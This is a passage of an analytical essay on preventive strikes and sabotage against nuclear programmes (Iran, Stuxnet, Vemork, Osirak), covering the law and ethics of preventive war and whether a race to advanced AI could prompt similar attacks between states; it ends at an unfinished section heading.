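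Inspectors do not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels there.

Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as legal cover for bombing. Both attacks followed critical IAEA findings, but this does not show that the findings were wrong. A government in Iran's position may still conclude that cooperating with inspectors would help a future attacker.

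The fighting had not completely stopped by 18 November. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft had struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island the day before and that Iran was firing drones at Bahrain. Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said in the previous week that the war was militarily over or needed no further force.

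Some evidence suggests that the strikes are still holding Iran back. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But he also told the Security Council that remote monitoring was no substitute for access. Satellite images can show whether anyone is clearing rubble at Fordow, but not what is happening in a tunnel.

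It is unknown whether the attacks have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Iran says, as it always has, that it does not want one. Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* mentions that some people inside the country have called for a change of policy since June 2025. These calls do not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and it would be unlikely to announce such a decision.

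### When strikes delay a programme and when they harden resolve

Strikes have worked best against a programme that depended on one known site and could not replace it without foreign help. Syria met both conditions. Iraq's reactor programme in 1981 also met them, but Iraq had the money and scientists to try another method. Iran in 2025 met neither, and it had already enriched the uranium it would need.

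Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief suggests the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive and suppliers too scarce. A state that can already produce its own bomb material is more likely to speed up, because it can rebuild faster and powerful people have a stake in the programme. States in between could go either way. This is plausible, but Iraq doesn't fit it well, because its programme was not very advanced in 1981 and it responded with a far larger effort. A government's wealth and its fear of the attacker probably matter as much as its technical progress.

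The best time to strike is therefore early, which creates what Kreps and Fuhrmann call a paradox. The attacks that caused delay came well before any weapon was imminent. At that stage, an attacker has the weakest legal case, can expect the most condemnation, and knows least about whether the programme would ever succeed. But if the attacker waits until the weapon seems close, as in Bas and Coe's model, the rival may already have spread its work over several sites and trained the people who could rebuild them.

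The outcome also depends on what follows the strike. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a bombed state will probably keep trying to build a bomb unless someone addresses the fears that made it want one or offers it something for giving up. Force can lead to inspections if the target has lost a war and has to accept them. American bombers missed much of Iraq's programme in 1991, but UN inspectors went in afterwards, and Iraq never got a bomb. In Iran, by contrast, the bombing caused inspectors to leave.

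## What has sabotage achieved?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with software about fifteen years before they bombed it. The software killed nobody, and the plant's managers did not at first realise they were under attack. Sabotage can avoid many of the drawbacks of an air strike, but it depends on secrecy, which limits what it can achieve.

### Why a state may prefer sabotage to bombing

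Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, draws on investigative reporting to describe how the American operation began. Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz, and President George W. Bush thought he could either support Israel if it attacked or keep negotiating with Iran, which might not reassure Israel. Another American war after Iraq seemed politically impossible. Bush asked for a third option, and military planners suggested a cyber operation. The operation was therefore meant to restrain Israel as well as delay Iran's nuclear program.

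A saboteur can deny what it did, and the target can pretend that little happened. A leader who does nothing after a visible bombing looks weak, but he can call broken machines an accident. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in November 2010 that his staff had caught a virus before it did any harm. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from inspectors' data that the damage may have been far more serious than Iran admitted. The scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis think cyber operations can sometimes release pressure in this way, because they let a government act against a rival without open force.

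Sabotage can also make the target distrust its own staff and equipment. At Natanz, the control room displayed normal readings recorded earlier while the centrifuges were breaking, and the managers blamed human error. Tampered supplies can have a similar effect. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish electrical parts at Iran's pilot enrichment plant, though the damage was limited. Iran bought many parts through smugglers, so it could not easily ask the manufacturers to check them.

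### What secrecy costs

A state deters others by showing what it can do to them. A saboteur can't easily do this, because a target that learns the method can repair the weakness. If a reactor seems to have broken down by itself, other governments that might build one don't get the warning that a bombing would give them, so the saboteur gains only the delay.

In the earlier numerical example of Fearon's model, one period of delay was worth 0.27 to the declining state. Suppose sabotage gains that state one period, and retaliation would reduce its payoff by 0.5. The operation is worthwhile if the chance of exposure and retaliation is 20 per cent, because the expected loss is 0.1, but not if the chance is 60 per cent, because the expected loss is then 0.3.

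Staying hidden also limits the damage sabotage can do. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations involve trade-offs between speed, intensity and control, and he later added secrecy. Stuxnet, the Natanz malware, is an example. Ralph Langner, who analysed it, concluded that its designers meant it to do damage gradually. It also spread well beyond its target, and Albright and colleagues warned that hostile states might modify it for use against American power grids.

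### Vemork and the ferry, 1942–44

German scientists needed heavy water, a rare form of water, to sustain a chain reaction in the reactor they were trying to build. The only plant that made it in quantity was at Vemork in occupied Norway. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four Allied operations against the plant and its stocks. The first failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed, along with one of the aircraft towing them. Forty-one men died in the crashes or were killed afterwards by the Germans.

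In February 1943 nine Norwegian commandos got into the plant and blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017), Germany lost about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and all the commandos escaped. The Germans repaired the equipment within two months, but the plant produced nothing for five months.

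The Americans then bombed Vemork in November 1943, with 140 or 173 aircraft depending on the account. The bombs killed at least 21 Norwegians and hardly damaged the heavy-water equipment, which was in a cellar. They did less damage to it than nine men had done earlier, but the Germans expected more raids and stopped production for good. When the Germans tried to move their remaining stock to Germany in February 1944, three saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

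Jomar Brun, who had helped design the Vemork plant, calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from it, half of what Germany might have received without the attacks. The attacks had no effect on Germany's attempt to build a bomb, which it had given up by the autumn of 1942, before the first operation. Its physicists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three or four years. Njølstad and colleagues think the shortage of heavy water probably helped prevent a chain reaction in the more modest reactor project that Germany continued.

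Germany had already given up on building a bomb, but the Allies did not know this, and the operations helped to relieve their fear of one. At least 80 people died in the four operations. Given what the Allies knew at the time, the risk probably seemed worth taking.

### Iraq's reactor cores, 1979

In April 1979, explosions in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, damaged the cores of the two reactors that France was about to ship to Iraq. French police said they had no idea who was responsible, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *No Clue As to Identity of Saboteurs of French Nuclear Plant*. French magazines suspected Israel, Palestinians hostile to Iraq, or West German terrorists.

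Reiter attributes the explosions to Israeli agents. Michael Ron, an Israeli nuclear engineer, has since described the operation in a memoir. The Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had expected to destroy the equipment completely but only damaged it, according to Shafaq News' article on the memoir, *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims*. An anonymous caller claimed responsibility on behalf of an unknown environmental group, which French intelligence suspected the Mossad had invented.

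Estimates of the delay vary widely. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported soon after the explosions that rebuilding would take two years, and Time's *Attack* gives the same figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the delay at six months. France sent Iraq about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel in 1980, which suggests that the project recovered in well under two years. Some had hoped that the sabotage would give France an excuse to supply a less dangerous fuel, but it did not do so.

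Even a six-month delay may have mattered to Israel, which wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor started. Without the sabotage, the reactor might already have been running when Israel attacked in June 1981.

More attacks followed the one in France. In June 1980 Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq's nuclear programme, was murdered in a Paris hotel. That August, three bombs exploded at an Italian company that was making equipment Iraq could use to separate plutonium, and scientists and technicians began to receive threatening letters. Ford lists these in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* among the acts Israel may have carried out, and judges that none of Israel's methods weakened Saddam's determination to get a bomb. Prime Minister Begin seems to have reached the same conclusion, because in October 1980 he urged his cabinet to approve destroying the reactor.

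### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet broke centrifuges by making them spin at damaging speeds. The United States and Israel planned the operation for several years, and it involved the CIA, the National Security Agency and an Israeli military intelligence unit. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Albright and colleagues used IAEA inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, which implies that they had broken. But the machines were unreliable, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth could fail in an ordinary year.

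| Centrifuges at Natanz | Number |
|---|---|
| Installed at the peak, November 2009 | 8,692 |
| Disconnected in the worst-affected section by February 2010 | 1,804 |
| Replaced, so presumably broken | About 1,000 |
| Expected to fail in an ordinary year, at 10 per cent | About 870 |

If Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, it did slightly more damage in a few months than ordinary breakdowns did in a year. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the losses but could not rule out badly made parts. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the types of equipment that Stuxnet was designed to attack. Langner, by contrast, had no doubts about the malware's purpose, and he expected the true losses to be much higher than 1,000.

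Iran's output of enriched uranium rose while centrifuges at its Natanz plant were breaking. The plant had spares, and its operators may have replaced broken machines first in the sections that were producing. Six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in the worst-affected section were still idle in August 2010, but hundreds of new machines had arrived, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

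Estimates of how much time Stuxnet gained differ even more than those for Iraq's reactor. Officials in the Obama administration told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of any serious setback circumstantial and thinks Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

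That growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop Iran, but the stock might have grown faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues note that output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. The attack probably delayed the plant's expansion by some months. The officials' estimate of up to two years is harder to accept, because they had an interest in the operation's success and outsiders cannot check how they arrived at that figure.

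### Was it a new strategic weapon?

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Jon Lindsay, 2013) argues that two of the world's most capable intelligence powers needed years of work to cause, at best, a temporary slowdown in enrichment. When Stuxnet became public in 2010, many commentators feared that cyberwar was imminent. Some scholars argued that cyber weapons would help weak states against strong ones, make attack easier than defence, and undermine deterrence because attackers could stay anonymous. Lindsay argued that the case supported the opposite conclusions. He thought such a complex weapon was more useful to strong states than to weak ones, and easier to defend against than people assumed. He also thought that states find cyber operations most attractive when deterrence is working, presumably because they then want to avoid anything that might start a war.

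Healey accepts that cyber operations are difficult but thinks sceptics underestimate them. An attacker can hit many systems at once, and the effects of repeated operations may add up. He also argues that past operations were mild because states were unwilling to take greater risks, so a government that feared for its survival might attempt something much worse. This is a reasonable objection to drawing general limits from one case, but it depends on what states might do, while Lindsay has evidence of what two states managed after years of preparation.

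Lindsay later put less weight on Stuxnet as a single event. He planned to present it, in a talk at the Hertie School, as part of two decades of covert campaigns. Judging those campaigns as a whole means estimating how much delay all the tampering, malware and explosions caused together, which is even harder than measuring the effect of Stuxnet alone.

Some of those campaigns may have targeted scientists' calculations as well as their machines. In April 2026 security researchers described malware called fast16, which spreads through a network and quietly alters the results of engineering and physics simulations. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says it was probably American and was used against Iran years before Stuxnet. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a first-hand analysis of the code, found that it was tailored to a very specific mathematical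 model, but describes Iran only as a plausible target. The method is credible and would be hard for a victim to notice, but it is not known whether it delayed anyone's programme. Reiter records an earlier attempt to corrupt research, in which Israel filed a false laser patent in the late 1970s to mislead Arab nuclear scientists.

### Killings and explosions in Iran

Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. In November 2020 another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. The delay these killings caused to the programme is hard to estimate. Killing a specialist does the most harm when few others have the same knowledge, and by 2010 Iran had been training nuclear engineers for decades. The killings may also have frightened others away from the work,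 but such an effect would leave little evidence.

Explosions did more visible damage. In July 2020 one wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iranian officials admitted it could slow their production. The Intercept (2021) reported that another explosion in April 2021 cut both the main and the backup power to the plant. Iran had buried the centrifuge halls more than 50 feet underground to protect them from air strikes, so the saboteurs damaged machines that bombers would have struggled to reach.

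Iran said it could quickly repair the damage, but Albright thought the sudden loss of power had probably destroyed some of the centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. If he was right, repairing the damage would have taken more than restoring the electricity.

### When sabotaged states retaliated

At Vemork the commandos wore British uniforms so that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local people. This did not fully work. The CIA's *The Vemork Action* describes how German troops searching for the saboteurs burned and plundered even tourist cabins. But the raid could not start a war between Germany and Britain, because they were already at war.

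Iran's known responses to sabotage stopped short of open war, and it often chose a different target from the one its enemies had hit. Scholars cited by Aanonsen say that Iran's security services made cyber attack and defence priorities after Stuxnet. In August 2012 malware erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. The attack may have been revenge for similar malware that had struck Iran's own oil industry that April, rather than for Stuxnet. In February 2012, a month after the fourth scientist's death, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel accused Iran, which denied involvement.

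Iran also responded by expanding the programme. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. Two days after the explosion of April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, and President Hassan Rouhani presented this as an answer to the sabotage. Iran may have wanted more leverage anyway, because it was negotiating with the United States and other powers that month. Still, the uranium that the IAEA could no longer account for after the 2025 bombing came from the enrichment that began that week.

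These cases may make retaliation look more common than it is, because a target that mistakes sabotage for an accident has nobody to retaliate against, and historians may never learn of the sabotage. They may also make sabotage look safer than it would be between equally powerful states. Iraq and Iran were both weaker than the states they suspected, so they had good reason to avoid a war.

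## Is a preventive attack lawful or just?

Most international lawyers consider preventive attacks illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. D'Alessandra (2026) describes two exceptions in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself or an ally against an armed attack, using no more force than it needs.

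Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how literally to read that condition. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic describes three positions, according to Middle East Eye. The strictest requires a state to wait until an attack has taken place. The second allows it to strike first if an attack is imminent. The broadest also allows force against threats the state expects in the future, especially threats to its survival. Only the broadest position would permit a preventive attack, and Milanovic writes that most international lawyers find it untenable.

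### The Caroline test

The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in 1837. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met this test, according to *The Merits of the Case*.

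Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, argues that a state may strike first once its enemy has prepared its forces and decided to attack, but not merely because the enemy is hostile. He considers Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967 lawful because he believes Egypt was about to launch a large attack. Israel's raid on Osirak fails Weller's test because Iraq had no nuclear weapon to attack with.

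### The last window of opportunity

The Caroline test is harder to accept for weapons that leave no time to respond, because a state that waits until a nuclear missile is ready to launch may be unable to stop it. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) therefore defends a looser test, under which a state may strike first if its rival is committed to attacking, the rival is able to do so, and the state is in its last window of opportunity to defend itself. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and illegal unless the Security Council has approved it.

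The article applies this test to Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. It cites Ayatollah Khamenei's repeated calls for Israel's destruction as evidence of intent, and argues that a government that makes such threats should bear the risk that others will take them seriously. Capability is harder to establish, because American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The article would also count a weapon Iran was likely to acquire soon, since Iran could assemble one in secret and store it underground. But the United States and Iran had scheduled more talks for 15 June, two days after Israel attacked, so there may have been time for diplomacy. The article concludes that lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

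If a weapon that the rival does not yet have counts towards capability, the capability condition is met when the rival will soon be able to attack. The case for force then depends almost entirely on proving that the rival intends to. Public threats are weak evidence that it has decided to attack, and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that hostile words alone cannot justify force. The last-window test also favours late attacks, but Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that delayed nuclear programmes came well before a weapon was near.

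The legal case for attacking Iran again in February 2026 was weaker. D'Alessandra finds no evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent, and the 2025 bombing had already set back the nuclear programme. The United States told the Security Council that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. Some lawyers think that states already at war don't have to justify each new attack separately. An article from CERL, a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, had made this argument for Israel in 2025. D'Alessandra replies that there were no active hostilities between the United States and Iran just before the attack.

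Secretary of State Rubio offered another justification, which he later retracted. He said Israel was about to attack anyway and Iran would have retaliated against American forces. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, quoted by D'Alessandra, answers that a state cannot claim self-defence against retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out. If it has influence over the attacker, it must first try to stop the attack.

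Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, thought that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused, he argued, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, according to Iranians.Global. This is reasonable for a programme that is years from completion, but it could not have worked against the Soviet Union in 1949, because the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could veto its decisions.

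### How states have reacted

Israel said the Osirak raid was self-defence. The UN Security Council condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. The Council stressed that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. The General Assembly later called the raid an act of aggression in *Resolution 36/27*.

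These condemnations had few practical consequences for Israel. The United States briefly held up the delivery of four F-16s, but it also opposed Israel's expulsion from the IAEA. Other attackers faced less criticism. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant at least seven times between 1984 and 1988, and the Security Council never condemned those raids specifically.

After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. It did not mention the reactor, claimed there had been no damage, and did not ask the Security Council to meet. In April 2008 the Council discussed nuclear proliferation one day after American officials had publicly described the reactor, and still did not mention the attack. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said he was horrified by how little protest there had been. The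 lack of protest does not show that governments thought the attack lawful, because Syria had good reason not to draw attention to a reactor it had hidden from inspectors, and other governments could hardly protest on its behalf while it denied any damage.

Governments were divided over the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany affirmed its right to defend itself, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part. Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026).

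On 11 March 2026 the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking its Arab neighbours. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. In *The Best Available Self-Defense*, Khachatryan (2026) attributes the omission to the American veto rather than to any finding that the strikes were lawful.

The law could change if enough states came to accept preventive attacks. Customary law changes when states act in a certain way because they believe the law allows it, so political support for a strike is not enough. The Canadian and Australian statements endorsed the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb, which is different from endorsing a legal right to attack. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) maintains that there is still an expert consensus that the war was illegal. However,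 the states' mild reactions suggest that an attacker with powerful friends can expect few penalties.

### Which targets are lawful?

The law of armed conflict is a separate body of law that governs what each side may attack once fighting starts, whoever started it. Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military targets, when an attack could release "dangerous forces" such as radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

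This protection covers power stations but not research reactors, enrichment plants or stores of spent fuel. A power station loses its protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed it.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. After the Osirak raid, Sweden proposed a broader ban on attacking nuclear facilities. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted it to cover both military and civilian sites, but the Netherlands and Sweden feared this would protect weapons programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiations had faded out by 1993. India and Pakistan did agree not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including research reactors and enrichment plants, which shows that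 even hostile states can accept a wider ban.

Data centres have no special protection, so the general rule in Article 52 of the protocol would apply. An attacker may hit a civilian facility only if the facility makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. The American version of the rule also allows attacks on industries that sustain the enemy's war effort.

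The strikes on data centres in 2026 made this a practical question. A centre that runs an army's targeting software would be a lawful target, although the attacker would have to consider any hospitals or banks that rely on the same building. A centre training a commercial model is harder to classify. The army might use the model later, but that possibility is weak evidence that the centre contributes to military action. A preventive attack fits poorly with the requirement that a target make such a contribution, because the attacker wants to destroy something for what it may contribute later.

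### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Sabotage can avoid some of these rules, because Article 2(4) prohibits force but not every hostile act. No treaty defines when a cyber operation amounts to force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by lawyers convened by a NATO-affiliated research centre, proposes comparing the operation's scale and effects with those of physical weapons. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and only an armed attack entitles the victim to respond with force in self-defence. The United States does not recognise this distinction between force and armed attack.

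| Operation | Probable legal status |
|---|---|
| Bombing an enrichment plant | Force, and an armed attack |
| Malware that physically breaks centrifuges | Force, but perhaps not an armed attack |
| Malware that only falsifies research results | Probably below force, but may unlawfully violate sovereignty |
| Copying designs | Not force, and no general ban on spying |
| Refusing to sell parts | Not force, and usually lawful |

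Stuxnet falls in the second row. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that it was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack. The fast16 malware, which altered simulation results, would probably fall in the third row unless the errors caused physical damage. Some governments would also count serious non-physical harm as force, so the boundary between the two rows is not settled.

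Sabotage below the threshold can still be illegal. A state may sometimes respond to another's violation of international law with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful, but Khachatryan notes that countermeasures must not involve force. Iran's violation of its safeguards obligations might therefore have justified some harmless interference, but not breaking its centrifuges. Rivals cannot use this argument against a programme that violates no obligation.

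### When might prevention be just?

A preventive attack might be illegal and still be morally right. The case for one usually depends on five premises:

1. A state may use force to protect its people from grave and unjust harm.
2. The rival will probably cause such harm once it has the weapon.
3. By then, defence will be impossible or will cost many more lives.
4. Nothing milder than an attack will stop the programme.
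5. The attack will do less harm than it prevents.

The second premise is usually the hardest to establish, because it depends on a decision that the rival's leaders may not have made yet. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would become more aggressive, but it did not. The fifth premise is weaker if an attack makes the rival try harder, as Iraq did after the attack on Osirak.

The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), considers an older argument that states should fight early to preserve the balance of power, because waiting means fighting later on worse terms. This resembles the reasoning in Fearon's model. Walzer rejects the argument because power is always shifting, so states that accepted it would fight endless wars. He allows a state to strike first only against a "sufficient threat". For a threat to be sufficient, the rival must clearly intend to do harm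 and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger.

This is looser than the Caroline test. Walzer thinks Israel was right to strike first in 1967 but, unlike Weller, doubts that Egypt's leaders had decided to attack. In 2002 he went further and suggested that modern weapons might have narrowed the moral gap between preemptive and preventive attacks. He gave Osirak as a possible example, although he opposed invading Iraq.

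David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks which rule would have the best results if every state could apply it for itself. He rejects a general permission to attack growing rivals, but defends an exception for threats from "rogue states", by which he means militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. This exception would not cover every rival in Fearon's model, because the rising state there need not be aggressive.

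Critics of preventive war argue that a general permission to wage it would make every rising state a target. Each state would also have to fear that its rivals might use the same permission. In Schelling's model, a small rise in that fear can make both sides attack even though neither wants war.

It is unclear how much legal or moral rules change such fears, since governments sometimes attack in violation of them. But shared expectations about what is acceptable can affect decisions. President Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 because he expected a severe backlash.

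A different problem with a narrow exception is that the state that wants to attack also decides whether the exception applies. Nearly every government can find a rival it considers dangerous and violent. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 that a state should present its evidence to an international body before attacking and accept penalties if the evidence proved false. The penalties could discourage careless claims, but presenting the evidence first would warn the target, and a powerful state might refuse to accept the penalties.

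A preventive strike may kill people who have done nothing to deserve it, even if the rival's leaders intend to attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers this one of the main moral problems with preventive war, because soldiers in a country that has not attacked anyone have usually done no wrong. The Osirak raid killed Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, although Israel said it chose a Sunday because it expected the foreign technicians to be off work.

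## Would advanced AI give states the same reason to attack?

A government that feared a rival's AI programme would face much the same choice as one that feared a rival's bomb, but it would know less about what it was trying to stop. Burdette and Demelash, writing for RAND, studied this choice as a political problem. They asked how rapid progress towards AGI, if it continued, would affect international stability, and took no position on whether AGI is technically close.

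In the framework Clark quotes, pressure to attack depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict includes excessive demands as well as war, so the framework covers what the declining state fears in Fearon's model.

### Four sources of pressure

In Fearon's model, the dangerous shifts in power are large, sudden and lasting, and some experts expect AGI to cause such a shift. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. An army with a new drone design, for example, still needs factories to build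 it. If the sceptics are right, a rival would lose power in steps that are each too small to be worth a war.

AGI would also be harder to recognise than a bomb. A nuclear test shows everyone that the weapon works, but no single event would show that an AI system had become capable enough to change the balance of power. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about whether it had.

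How effective an attack would be depends on how much a programme relies on a few large data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker would have less to gain. This is sensible, but a rival that sees them being built may decide to attack before they are finished. Tirpitz worried about this kind of "danger zone" while building the German fleet.

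The risks look very different from those at Osirak. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them, whereas the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might still attack if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Leaders would find it hard to be confident of avoiding a general war after bombing a nuclear power, which is probably a large part of why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely. Deniable sabotage would carry less risk.

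Leaders who expect conflict anyway have less reason to delay an attack. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese officials could take such statements as a warning of what America would do with a lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so its government may not see the contest as all or nothing.

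An attack might also bring about the state-run programme that the attacker feared, as Israel's attack in Iraq arguably did. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which reviews the arguments about whether rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project, notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. It predicts that the government will take a more active role if China starts sabotaging these companies.

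### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A hypothetical example suggests one reason why. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, each with a 50 per cent chance of winning a war. If only one had AGI, its chance would be 80 per cent, and if both had it, the chances would be even again.

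| Situation of the state deciding whether to attack | Chance of winning a war today | Average chance later | Expected loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even race to AGI | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rival is 80 per cent likely to get AGI first and keep it to itself | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Rival is certain to get AGI first and keep it to itself | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| State has a monopoly, and a challenger is certain to catch up | 80% | 50% | 30 |

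The first row fits Bas and Coe's finding about evenly matched rivals. A monopolist about to lose its lead has as much to lose as a state certain to be beaten. But before anyone has AGI, leaders can hardly be certain that a rival will get it, or that it will be worth having. A monopolist has seen the technology work and knows what it would lose. It may also use AGI to find targets or limit retaliation.

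The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, which is a reason for caution about this finding. A state with AGI might have better intelligence than American leaders had then, but it could also feel secure enough to wait. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. A monopolist that could not stop spies from copying its model weights would gain less by bombing a rival's laboratory.

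Even so, a monopoly could be dangerous for a long time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risks of AGI, including preventive war, could arise long after someone has built it. The monopolist might face one challenger after another and would have to decide each time whether to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider sabotage relatively easy, so they are much less confident that rivals would hold back.

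The two sides are partly talking about different acts. Burdette and Demelash's working paper of May 2025 compares the likelihood of preventive wars, while *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares that of preventive attacks. Both versions specifically call war unlikely. Malware that ruins a training run is an attack, but it need not lead to war. Sabotage could therefore become common without contradicting either version, as long as it stayed limited.

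*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence should expect a serious risk of war between great powers. The reasons for racing also give a rival reason to attack, because anything valuable enough to race for is also worth keeping from someone else. The paper allows three exceptions: the rival does not realise how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. It describes secrecy as probably impossible at the scale required.

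The last exception is consistent with the first row of the table, since a state that expects to win has no reason to attack. But the list leaves out rivals that understand the danger and expect to lose, yet hold back because an attack would fail or do more harm than good. American leaders held back for such reasons in the 1940s and 1960s. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a good case that a race would create a motive to attack, but motive is only one part of a state's decision.

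### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

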